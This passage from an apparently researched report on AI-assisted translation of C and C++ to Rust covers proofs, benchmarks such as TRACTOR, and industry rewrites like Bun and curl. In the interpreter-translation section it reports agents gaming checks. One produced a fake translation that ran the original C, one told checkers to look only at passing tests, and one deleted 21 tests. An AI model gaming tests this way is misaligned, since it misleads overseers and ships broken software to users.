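But the C programs had only 13 lines on average, so the cost was about 22 cents a line. At that rate, proofs for the 100 million lines in the Great Refactor would cost $22 million, more than four times its budget for AI services. Larger programs may cost more per line. R2C2 also succeeded on a 312-line image library, but took almost 20 hours, about twice as long per line as the small programs.

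A proof also depends on its assumptions. R2C2 relies on mathematical descriptions of LLVM IR and of the library functions that programs call, and an error in one of these could make a proof misleading. The researchers also chose by hand which inputs to allow. A proof that allows only non-empty lists, for example, doesn't apply if the real program receives an empty one.

### When the code is the only specification

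All these methods use the C program as the standard of correctness, even though it is being replaced because it does some things wrong. For example, the C password check accepts nine A's but the safe Rust version rejects them, so a differential fuzzer would report a difference. Sim and colleagues' filter might not remove this input, because the C program does not crash on it and may give the same answer every time. An AI system told to eliminate all differences could even bring back the security hole by using unsafe code.

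The C standard treats writing past the end of a buffer as undefined behaviour, which means that it sets no requirements for what the program does. Kim and colleagues therefore aim to prove refinement instead of exact equality. Refinement means that the Rust program does only what the C program was allowed to do. Since a C program may do anything after undefined behaviour, the Rust program may reject the password or stop with an error.

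Checking tools can still raise false alarms. R2C2 reported 23, of which 20 involved sums too large for their type. The C standard leaves the result of such a sum undefined, but the compiler had turned it into an ordinary negative number before R2C2 compared the programs. R2C2 then treated that number as behaviour the Rust version had to match.

Refinement does not establish what users need. Suppose an image library accepts files from a popular camera that state the wrong size. A stricter Rust version might follow the image format more closely, but the camera's users could no longer open their photos. There may be no test or document to warn the translator. Conversely, if the C program has a faulty rule about who may read a file, a perfect translation will keep the fault.

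In the other two mistakes that R2C2 found, the C program can carry on when it runs out of memory, while the Rust version stops. Kim and colleagues count this as an error, but say some people may accept it because it is a normal way to write Rust. Stopping might not matter in a photo app, but it could in a pump controller.

A blog post on kirancodes.me argues that translating C to Rust is not a well-defined problem. C code allows many things its programmer never intended to use. For example, a simple counting loop stores its counter at a memory address, where other code could change it. Preserving every such possibility would require unsafe Rust, so a safe translation has to leave some out. The post adds that Rust has no complete mathematical definition, which makes it hard to prove any translation correct.

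R2C2 gets around the lack of a definition by comparing the programs in LLVM IR. A translator can also often check whether anything uses the loop counter's address. But no tool can work out from the code alone which quirks users depend on, so someone who knows the software may have to decide.

### The extra difficulties of C++

C++ has features that make a program's behaviour harder to see and to reproduce in Rust:

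- Templates let programmers write code once and have the compiler create a version for each type of data. Rust's generics are similar, but programmers must state in advance what those types need to be able to do.
- Inheritance lets one type take over the data and functions of another. Rust types can share functions but cannot inherit data.
- Exceptions let an error jump straight out of several functions to the code that handles it. Rust functions normally return errors as values, so each function has to pass them on.
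- Destructors run automatically when an object reaches the end of its life, for example to release a lock. Rust has an equivalent, but the translation must run it at the same moment.

*Cpp2Rust* (Popescu, Gouveia and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to translate some C++ programs into entirely safe Rust. The translated program checks ownership as it runs, so the tool doesn't need to work it out beforehand. If the program follows a pointer to something it has already deleted, it stops instead of reading freed memory.

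These checks can slow a program down. The team translated two programs totalling 13,000 lines. WOFF2, which compresses fonts, became only 2 per cent slower at compression, but Brunsli, which compresses JPEG images, became six times slower because it relies heavily on pointer arithmetic. The tool also supports only part of C++. A commenter on signa11's forum thread *Cpp2Rust* says it cannot handle exceptions, multiple inheritance or multi-threaded code, among other features.

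*Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the missing specification with AI. The system first lists what the C++ program must do, including the functions it offers to other programs, how it handles errors and what data it changes. It then designs and writes a Rust version from this list. AI agents revise the result until it compiles, matches the list and contains as little unsafe code as possible.

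On seven C++ projects averaging 7,700 lines, Req2Rust's translations passed 91.9 per cent of the tests. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the same DeepSeek model, reached 69.5 per cent. The gap was wider on five parts of the operating system OpenHarmony, at 87.9 against 45.4 per cent. Some of the difference arose because Claude Code changed interfaces. It passed only 3.3 per cent of the tests for one messaging library, largely because it had changed how other programs create and read messages. That change would be a serious problem if the library had to work with existing software.

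When the researchers removed the step that compares the Rust code with the list, all seven projects still compiled but passed only 28.1 per cent of the tests. The messaging library, for example, recorded that an operation had finished but no longer notified the application. Rust's compiler accepts such code because a missing notification is not a memory error.

Req2Rust's translations contained slightly more unsafe code than Claude Code's, partly because they kept necessary connections to the surrounding C++ software. In OpenHarmony's window manager, Claude Code mostly replaced calls to the graphics system with variables inside the Rust program. This avoided unsafe code, but changing those variables does not change what appears on the screen.

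## Controlled tests of AI translation, including DARPA's TRACTOR program

Developers of AI translators often choose their own test programs, which makes their scores hard to compare. A benchmark gives every system the same programs and the same tests. *CRUST-Bench*, which also supplied test programs for SACTOR, contains 100 C projects from GitHub, averaging 958 lines each. Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote an outline of a safe Rust version of each project by hand, with the data types and the first line of every function but no working code. The AI has to fill in the functions, and it solves a project only if the result compiles and passes every test.

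Scores have risen quickly. In the original results on the *CRUST-Bench* website, OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 15 per cent of the projects on its first attempt and 37 per cent once it could see compiler errors and failed tests. By August 2025, Claude Opus 4 had reached 22 per cent on a first attempt, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 48 per cent with feedback. *Generative Compilation* (July 2026) reports that GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 can solve around 80 of the 100 projects without feedback. Some of the gain, though probably not most of it, could come from newer models having seen the public benchmark in training.

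The hand-written outlines make the task easier because they settle many of the questions about ownership that C leaves open. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents another AI translator, tested how much this matters on 24 of the projects, most longer than 1,000 lines. The translator solved 22 with the human outlines and 22 with AI-written ones, so AI can apparently settle the ownership questions itself in projects of this size.

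### DARPA's TRACTOR program

TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) sets harder tests and scores more than whether a translation passes them. Wallach took the idea of replacing C to DARPA in December 2022. DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) announced the program that July, and six teams began work in June 2025. The goal is Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would produce. The teams' methods range from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language theory:

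- Intel's system, IDEAS, has a language model do all the translating, under the control of ordinary software.
- Galois and Immunant, the companies that developed C2Rust, are working with the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes their two tools. CRISP rewrites C in small steps with a mixture of AI and rule-based analysis, and CLEAR checks that the old and new programs behave alike.
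- The universities of Wisconsin–Madison, California at Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois have a $5 million award for ForCLift, which combines language models with formal proof. Alvin Cheung, one of its leaders, told Barrett-Wilt in 2025 that extending their method to C and Rust was "still a complex and unsolved problem".

MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs the TRACTOR tests. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden et al., 2026) describes two sets of small C programs, called batteries, and three larger "milestone projects". The laboratory releases some programs six months before an evaluation and keeps the others hidden. During the evaluation, a translator receives the C code but not the test inputs or expected results.

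The evaluators assess correct behaviour, safety, performance and style, in roughly that order of importance. To measure safety, they count the operations that actually need unsafe Rust, because an unsafe block can also contain harmless code. Even this count needs human interpretation. In one team's output, an unsafe wrapper was supposed to call a safe function but did all the work itself instead.

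Battery 01 avoids most of what makes C hard to translate. Its programs use no heap memory and do only one thing at a time. Battery 02 adds heap memory, several pointers that can change the same data, and pointers to functions. It still leaves out concurrency (doing several things at once), processor instructions embedded in the C code, and data structures whose parts own one another in a circle. Later batteries may include these, since the laboratory plans to make each one harder. TRACTOR as a whole covers only C, not C++.

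The six teams had an average pass rate of 82.2 per cent in the program's first evaluation, on Battery 01, according to results cited by ORBIT's developers. The best team's rate was 98.7 per cent and the worst team's was 48.0 per cent. Wallach cautioned in early 2026 that it was too soon to say which teams were winning.

ORBIT's developers also tested it on 13 of the programs that the teams had failed most often, and it completed nine. In two of the other four, the mistakes were small. One C program raises a number to a power, which C does with 64-bit precision even if the number has only 32 bits. The Rust version used 32 bits throughout and sometimes gave a slightly different answer. The other program prints text with a C function that stops at the first zero byte, but the Rust function that replaced it prints everything.

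General-purpose models have improved so much that Wallach asked in a 2026 keynote whether TRACTOR was still necessary. He answered that translation is hard enough, but "evidence of code equivalence is harder still". The program ultimately has to convince a team to abandon its old C code, and legacy software often lacks the tests that would show whether the new version works. The CRUST-Bench scores support this answer. Models have got much better at writing Rust, but the benchmark's projects came with tests.

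### How Intel's IDEAS works

IDEAS gives its language model very little freedom. Arvinte and Cornelius designed the system to translate one "symbol" at a time, meaning a function, data structure or global variable. Conventional software chooses the next symbol, starting with those that do not depend on others, and writes the prompt. The model returns Rust code for that symbol, but it cannot choose its own tasks or run the partly translated program. When symbols depend on one another in a circle, which would stop SACTOR, IDEAS translates them together.

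The prompt includes the Rust code already written for closely connected functions. For more distant functions it includes only the first line, because in safe Rust that line contains everything a caller needs to know to use memory safely. The prompt also has examples of how the C program uses the symbol. One C data structure, for instance, contains this field:

```c
void *hash_table;
```

`void *` is a pointer to data of an unstated type. In this case, the type is clear only from a function elsewhere in the code, which uses the data as a lookup index. When IDEAS included that function in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right Rust type in all ten attempts.

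A wrong choice of this kind can cause widespread problems, because every function that uses the data structure depends on it. IDEAS therefore has the model write code that converts the structure from C to Rust and back, and tests to check that nothing is lost in the conversion. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that the model could still get around this check by writing tests that always pass.

At the top of each translated file, IDEAS puts this line:

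```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

IDEAS makes the compiler reject any file that contains an unsafe block, so the model cannot satisfy the compiler by copying C's pointers into unsafe Rust. After a rejection, the model tries again, up to a set number of attempts. IDEAS allows unsafe code only in separate wrappers, which let the remaining C code call the new Rust functions so that the half-translated program can be tested after each symbol is translated. Once everything is in Rust, IDEAS removes the wrappers. The finished program has no unsafe code, but other C programs can no longer use it as a direct replacement for the original.

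Intel tried IDEAS on the 80 projects in Battery 02, which have between 150 and 3,000 lines each. A project counts as complete only if it passes all its tests:

| Model | Projects completed without test feedback | Projects completed with test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 70 |

Without feedback, Sonnet's translations passed 99 per cent of individual tests, but seven projects failed at least one. Newer models would probably do better.

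Experts wrote the tests that provided the feedback in this experiment. To see whether AI could write them instead, Intel asked Claude Mythos Preview for tests of the 68 C libraries in the battery. The goal was full branch coverage, which means running every outcome of every decision in the code, such as both the true and false results of an `if`. The tests reached a median coverage of about 91 per cent, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. Translations guided by them were as good as those guided by the experts' tests.

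This could help a lot with legacy software that has no tests. But none of these libraries was longer than 3,500 lines, and coverage measures only whether a test runs the code, not whether the test would detect a mistake in it.

### A large program at two cents a line

Arvinte and Cornelius also tried something much bigger. Git is the system most programmers use to track changes to their code, and libgit2 is a C library that lets other software use Git's functions. A modified version of it is TRACTOR's third milestone project. Using Claude Opus 4.6, IDEAS translated libgit2's example command-line program, with about 112,000 lines of C and 4,600 symbols, into about 116,000 lines of safe Rust. The largest circle of dependent symbols had 133 members. The average cost was 55 cents a symbol:

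4,600 × $0.55 ≈ $2,530

$2,530 ÷ 112,000 lines ≈ 2.3 cents a line

Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1,000 a line, about 44,000 times as much. At 2.3 cents a line, a billion lines would cost $23 million. The 100 million lines in the Great Refactor would cost $2.3 million, less than half of what that plan sets aside for AI services.

These figures are not directly comparable, however, because the industry estimate presumably covers working software, while the $2,530 bought a program that compiled and then failed. Its `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the Rust code compared the memory addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. The model had also left several file-handling functions empty and omitted parts of the database in which Git stores its files. Empty functions can still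 compile, and the compiler was the only check. The researchers had chosen not to use libgit2's tests because they wanted to find out how hard it would be for a person to repair the result.

The repair took eight hours of human work, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that cost about $6.50. If the human's time cost $100 an hour, the total would rise to about $3,340, or only 3 cents a line.

Checking the translation could cost much more than producing it. After the repair, libgit2's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. This is good evidence about one command on one set of files, but libgit2 has many other functions, and some of them change or delete people's work. R2C2's formal proofs of short programs cost 22 cents a line. At that rate, proving the whole translation correct would cost about $25,000, ten times as much as the translation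 itself. No one has shown that such proofs are possible for a program of this size.

### Interpreters as a harder test

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that are hard to translate for their size. An interpreter runs code written in another language, as mujs does with JavaScript. Interpreters often have to run code from strangers, so a memory error in one can be very useful to an attacker. They are hard to translate function by function because a single language feature, such as error handling, can involve code in many files.

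The team's system, Reboot, first removes features from the C program one or a few at a time, keeping a working program at every stage. The simplest version of mujs could only print text, and the next could also do arithmetic. AI agents translate the simplest version into Rust and then add the features back, testing the whole program at each stage. Other agents check the work and decide what to do when the translator gets stuck.

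Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into entirely safe Rust. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. If the longest program was also the most expensive, it cost about 8 cents a line, more than three times the cost per line of libgit2. A person had to intervene one to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time.

All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given, but each passed between 62 and 92 per cent of the tests that Wang and colleagues had written and the agents never saw. The Rust version of mujs, for example, passed all 187 of the known tests but only 163 of the 218 new ones.

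The security results were better. The team put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it, and tried the original attacks on both versions. None of the attacks corrupted memory in the Rust version. Fourteen of the vulnerabilities were gone, and four caused a less serious failure, such as a crash, instead of memory corruption. The remaining two still let an attacker crash the interpreter by exhausting its stack. This version of mujs passed only 78 per cent of the unseen tests, so a translation can be safe from memory errors and still be a poor replacement for the original. Five of the six translated interpreters typically took 28 to 51 per cent longer to run a test than the C versions.

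Some of the agents cheated. When the team gave them the 23,000-line interpreter without the step-by-step method, one produced a "translation" that ran the original C program. In a second attempt, the agent in charge told the checking agents to look only at tests that were already passing. Reboot did translate this interpreter with the step-by-step method, which suggests that smaller tasks make agents easier to supervise. Even so, in the translation of mujs, a checking agent deleted 21 tests, and a person had to correct it.

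### Mistakes that benchmarks miss

An error rate that is hard to detect in small projects can still break large ones. If a translator gets each symbol right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it translates a 50-symbol project without a mistake is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. This is close to the best score IDEAS achieved on Battery 02. For a program with 4,600 symbols, like libgit2, the chance is 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent, and someone would have to find an average of 4.6 mistakes.

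Tests may not find the faults in a translation. In one of ORBIT's experiments, an agent translated a 1,212-line C project from a single prompt. The result compiled and passed its tests, but it fully implemented only 64 per cent of the original functions. The agent had written 12 tests, whereas the C project had about 450.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) looked for this problem across the field. Of 34 AI translators, only one, Heimdall, came with a report of how its checker handled translations known to be wrong. For eleven, both the C programs and their Rust translations had been published in a form that others could run. Hassnain ran both versions of each program on new inputs and counted a difference only if the C program's behaviour was well defined.

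All eleven translators had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the published check had never compared the original program with its translation on an input that would reveal the fault.

Some of the faults were obvious once someone tried the right input. The standard tool `tail` prints the end of a file. One Rust version printed the last three lines when the command specified the last three bytes. In SACTOR's translation of a poker program, an unfinished function returned "true" for every card. The program's own test printed a failure message, but SACTOR checked only the test's exit code, which indicated success.

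Several of these translators date from 2024, so the number of defects is a poor guide to what current models would produce. Weak checking is a separate problem, and it affects TRACTOR's programs too. When ACTOR, a translator built around an AI agent, translates one of these programs, the translation counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Hassnain ran new tests on 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, including 26 that had counted as correct. Fourteen of the 26 differed from the C only in how they read numbers. For example, the C functions accept a number with a space before it, but the usual Rust function rejects it. That would rarely matter, but it could stop a program from reading old data files that someone still needs. The new tests probably missed other defects, because they may have caught fewer than half of the mistakes that Hassnain planted in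 ACTOR's other translations to check them.

The batteries' automatic scores also leave out inputs that cause undefined behaviour, such as the nine A's in the password check. Okhravi and colleagues would in principle like the Rust to reproduce whatever the compiled C program does with such inputs, but they currently assess these cases separately and informally. The scores therefore measure how well translation preserves a program's normal behaviour. They don't measure how the translated program responds to a typical memory attack, so confidence about that has to come from Rust's own guarantees.

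The choice of programs also favours the translators. Khatry and colleagues accepted only projects that had tests and compiled with standard tools, and excluded any tied to one kind of processor. For Battery 02, the evaluators heavily edited programs to remove features such as concurrency. The software in a pump controller may have few tests, run on an unusual processor and do several things at once. It may also control hardware directly, which Arvinte and Cornelius say rules out a completely safe translation. A score of 75 out of 80 on Battery 02 is therefore weak evidence that IDEAS could translate such software.

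## Reports from AI-assisted rewrites of working software

During 2026, several companies and open-source projects used AI to rewrite software that people use every day, unlike the translations produced for benchmarks, which nobody relies on. Some of these programs were originally written in C, C++ or Zig, a newer language that also leaves memory management to the programmer. Others were written in Python or TypeScript, which already protect memory, so moving them to Rust shows how fast AI can work but does little for memory safety.

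| Program | Original language | Size | Time | AI cost | New version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| giflib, rewritten by Google | C | 3,000 lines of C | – | – | Yes, at Google |
| Part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine | C++ | 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | – | Alongside the C++ version |
| Bun | Zig | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | $165,000 | Yes |
| curl, rewritten by outsiders | C | 185,000 lines of C | About 3 weeks | $8,600 | Not by the curl project |
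| GitHub's Copilot runtime | TypeScript | 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic's Messages API | Python | – | 1 week for a first version of the core | – | Yes |

These reports probably make AI-assisted rewrites look more successful than they typically are. Teams whose rewrites fail have little reason to write about them, and Google, GitHub and Anthropic, which owns Bun, all sell AI coding tools. Ladybird's developers don't sell such tools, however, and the account of the curl rewrite comes from a critic.

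### Replacing code that was not memory-safe

According to the Taipei journalist 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, used the Gemini model to translate the GIF library giflib from C to Rust. They kept the library's original interface so existing C programs could call the new version. Gemini sped up the work considerably, but people had to correct its handling of pointer ownership, especially where Rust and C meet. The summary in InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also stresses that AI translations still need human oversight.

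The team tested the small library by decoding more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and requiring the images to match bit for bit. They also ran 200 million rounds of fuzzing over six days, which exposed two faults in the original C code. One was a mishandled edge case in decompression. The other, introduced by an earlier patch, was a write past the end of a buffer. Outside researchers later reported the buffer error as CVE-2026-26740. It did not affect Google's servers, which were already running the Rust version.

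The Rust version is about as fast as the C one. The rewrite also let Google remove the sandbox that isolated image decoding, which shortened the longest delays but removed a layer of protection. A library with a C interface needs some unsafe Rust to follow the pointers it receives, and an error in that code would be easier to exploit without the sandbox.

Ladybird, an open-source web browser, is moving parts of its C++ code to Rust. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Ladybird's founder, Kling (2026), describes starting with the parts of the JavaScript engine that turn a page's code into bytecode, compact instructions that the browser runs. He chose them because they were fairly self-contained and had many tests. He decided himself what to translate and in what order, directed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with hundreds of small prompts, and then had several models look for mistakes.

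The Rust version had to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. It passed 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, with no regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output. He estimates the work would have taken him several months by hand.

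Requiring identical output made the translation easier to check, but the result reads like C++ written in Rust. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the project is ready to retire the C++ version. Until then, Ladybird's developers have to maintain both. Kling does not report what the translation cost or how much unsafe code it contains.

The Bun rewrite was about twenty times larger. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, and its developers kept having to fix use-after-free errors and other memory faults. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in Bun's account of the rewrite that he wanted to prevent such errors instead of fixing them one at a time. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and kept the structure of the original Zig code as far as possible.

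Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each field of every data structure had to stay valid, and recorded the answers for the translating agents. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Some of them soon began undoing one another's work because they were using the same version-control commands in the same folder, so Sumner banned those commands. At least two reviewing agents checked each change. They saw only the new code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

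Writing the code took little of the 11 days. The project's log shows almost 800,000 new lines on 4 May. None of this code worked at first, and the agents spent much of the remaining time on compiler errors and failed tests. Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, after it had passed the whole test suite on six platforms. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million checks. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so they could run them on both versions.

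The tests still missed some mistakes. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig added a file to a list and checked that it was in the right place. The Rust version put both steps inside `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of finished builds. The finished program never added the file, though the developers' test builds did.

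Another regression shows how Rust can limit the damage from a bad translation. An agent had left a placeholder block size of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. Large projects ran out of room in the smaller block, which exposed an old indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The Rust program stopped with an error message. On macOS and Linux, where Bun's developers had turned off Zig's bounds checks, the same indexing error would have made the Zig program write past the end of the block.

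In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were inside unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks are a single line that calls a C library or uses a pointer from C++. An outside analysis of the project's history, *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, lists a phase of work for wrapping more than 14,000 unsafe sites. Sumner expects the amount of unsafe code to fall, but not to zero, because Bun still depends on C and C++ software such as Safari's JavaScript engine.

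The boundary with C also produced a new memory error. The C library libuv keeps a pointer to a data channel until it finishes closing the channel, but the translated code freed the channel's memory immediately. The Rust compiler accepted this, but a reviewing agent caught the use-after-free before the merge.

The rewritten Bun has been part of Claude Code since 17 June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". The team has since put it through 11 rounds of AI security review. It also runs a fuzzer continuously on Bun's parsers, which led to about 15 fixes in 100 billion runs. These are good signs, but Sumner was writing only eight weeks after the merge, so rare faults may not have had time to appear.

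At list prices, the AI cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. That is 13 times the 2.3 cents a line that Intel spent on translating libgit2, but the resulting program passed its tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year for the rewrite.

The model he used later became unavailable for a time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* attributes this to US export controls. Controls on AI can therefore interrupt defensive work as well as attacks, unless they exempt defenders.

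### Faster rewrites with little gain in memory safety

GitHub's Copilot runtime runs the company's AI coding agents in products such as VS Code. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, argues that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. The old version was written in TypeScript, which is memory-safe, but it ran on V8, an engine written in C++. Toub's team wanted to remove V8 so that other programs could run Copilot's agents directly, and they report large improvements in speed and memory use.

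Rewriting a program usually means neglecting the old version for months or years. In 2000, the software writer Joel Spolsky called the browser company Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). Toub's team avoided this neglect by replacing one component at a time while the rest of the program stayed in TypeScript. They made the change in 128 steps and published 135 releases along the way (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026).

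GitHub's publicity credited the rewrite to "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. The AI cost about 15 cents a line, and Engineer's Codex puts Toub's own time at roughly three weeks. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub, who thinks the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

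Customers' programs send requests to Claude through Anthropic's Messages API. The API's traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and the company wanted to use less computing power for each request. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but that this was the easier part. Customers' programs often rely on quirks that no test covers, and nobody could write down a complete definition of correct behaviour. The engineers therefore used the old Python service as the standard, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the two versions.

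*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft similarly switched the runtime of Copilot Cowork, another AI product, from Python to Rust while it was live.

Old quirks can matter to users in ordinary ways. When Downie moved the blogging program DasBlog to a newer version of Microsoft's web software, without today's AI tools, Downie had to keep old web addresses and users' existing passwords working.

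GitHub and Anthropic had reason to pay for these rewrites, which made their software faster and cheaper to run. Much old C code is already fast, so rewriting it would mainly improve security. Its owners may be less willing to pay for that, particularly if an attack would mostly hurt their customers.

### How much critical software could follow

The successful rewrites had a demanding way to check the new code and a team that could decide to switch to it. Bun and Ladybird had tens of thousands of tests, Google had millions of GIF files, and Anthropic had a working service to compare against. Sumner and Kling led the projects they were rewriting. Google could replace giflib on its own servers without the agreement of the library's maintainers.

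Much critical C code probably lacks one or both of these advantages, though there seems to be no good measurement of how much. Engineers can make up for missing tests more easily when the software reads a common file format, because they can collect real files, as Google did. For a pump controller, they would need recordings of sensor readings and operators' commands, including some from rare emergencies. They would also have to check that the new version responds at the right moment. A water utility usually buys its controllers, so the manufacturer would have to decide whether to rewrite the software, and it may no longer support that controller.

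*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement that set a much more ambitious target of eliminating the company's C and C++ code, about a billion lines, by 2030. The guiding goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Galen Hunt, the Microsoft engineer behind the advertisement, later clarified that this was a research project to develop translation tools and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

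At the advertised rate, 20 engineers could translate a billion lines in a little over four years. But an engineer working 160 hours a month would have about half a second per line, so people could check very little of the code themselves. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise millions of lines in months. It warns that executives in government and finance would love to believe this, because old software is their biggest problem.

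The Bun rewrite showed that this speed is possible, running at almost 1.5 million lines a month with one engineer, Sumner, in charge. But Sumner had created Bun and knew it well, its tests were excellent, and he accepted thousands of unsafe blocks. A bank replacing a system whose programmers retired long ago would first have to recover much of that knowledge.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is being more cautious. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* announces a three-year PhD project at the University of Bristol, which Canonical is funding with matched support from UK Research and Innovation. The project aims to build a system that can turn hundreds of thousands of lines of C into safe, correct and maintainable Rust. The system will combine language models with fuzzing, more formal checks and automatic repair.

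The researchers will try it on AppArmor, which restricts what programs on a Linux machine can do, and snap-confine, which isolates applications that Ubuntu distributes in its "snap" format. Old software of this kind tends to have complicated build systems, unusual ways of handling errors and behaviour that depends on the platform. Security software also contains many of the low-level operations that are hardest to express in safe Rust. Canonical has not committed to using the translations, even if the project succeeds.

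If the work starts in late 2026, it will finish around the end of 2029, which is also the Great Refactor's deadline. The length of a PhD is weak evidence of how long translating AppArmor must take, and AI models will probably improve a great deal in that time. Canonical's caution is better evidence about adoption, because the company wants memory-safe software and has experts to assess it, but still won't promise to replace two of its own security tools with machine-written code.

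### Who maintains the new code

Once AI has translated a program, someone has to fix its bugs, respond to security reports and keep it compatible with other software. The original maintainers are the obvious people to do this, but they may not want the new version.

curl, a tool and library that many programs use to transfer data over the internet, is a clear example. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, discusses two Rust versions that outsiders produced without contacting him. In the more recent one, AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, at a claimed cost of less than 5 cents per line of C. Stenberg is not surprised that this was possible. The models had trained on curl's code for years, and the project has excellent documentation and thousands of tests.

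Stenberg objects that writing code once was never the hard part. While the agents were working, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the Rust version had none of these fixes. Users also rely on curl's long record of not breaking the programs that depend on it. He thinks it would take decades to find out whether a replacement could match that record.

AI could help a rewrite keep up with changes to the original. curl receives about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg accepts that the people behind the Rust versions could translate each one as it arrives. Delays would still be dangerous, because a faithful translation copies any mistakes in the original's logic. A security fix published for curl may therefore also reveal a hole in a Rust version, which attackers could use until someone translated, checked and released the fix.

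Stenberg also doubts that Rust would help curl very much. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, he attributes 14, or 17 per cent, to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. This is far below the 60 to 70 per cent that Wallach gives for Microsoft, Google and others. A commenter on Stenberg's post thought avoiding 14 vulnerabilities was a very good reason to switch. Whether it is depends partly on how serious those 14 were, since a count gives a minor information leak the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer.

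The money that the Great Refactor sets aside for maintainers could greatly help a volunteer who likes the idea but has no time. It would probably not persuade Stenberg, who does not believe in rewriting software in any language and prefers to keep improving his existing code.

Maintainers may be more willing to accept a translation they can recognise. Sumner says that anyone who understood Bun's Zig code can understand the Rust version, because the agents kept its structure. Kling made a similar choice for Ladybird. But such code is less idiomatic, and in Bun's case it has more unsafe blocks than Sumner wants to keep. DARPA's goal of idiomatic Rust could therefore make a translation better in the long run but harder for the existing team to take over.

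Even projects that welcome Rust want to control which rewrites they accept. Kling asks contributors to consult Ladybird's core team before they translate anything, so that they don't waste time on code the team cannot accept. Canonical has adopted Rust versions of some of Ubuntu's command-line tools, but it chose projects with mature tests and committed maintainers. A new translation from an unknown developer would lack that track record and community, however good the code was.

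Outsiders can instead publish a separate version, known as a fork. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a Rust port of the C software that supports OCaml programs. The port passes the OCaml compiler's original tests and contains no C, but it is a fork, so people who install OCaml in the usual way still get the C version.

A company that depends on a library can also replace it for its own use. The developers of ast-grep, a code search tool, used AI to rewrite the C core of its parser, Tree-sitter, in Rust. They keep the Rust version in their own repository and report that it makes ast-grep about 22 per cent faster. They did not have to persuade Tree-sitter's maintainers to adopt the rewrite, but they now have to maintain it themselves.

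Google took the same approach with giflib and has published its version as giflib-rs for others to use. This approach could spread quickly among large technology companies, which have the staff to maintain their own replacements, but it does much less for everyone else. When CVE-2026-26740 became public, Google was already safe, while anyone still using the affected C version needed a patch.

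## What memory-safe code has achieved in deployed systems, and what it leaves

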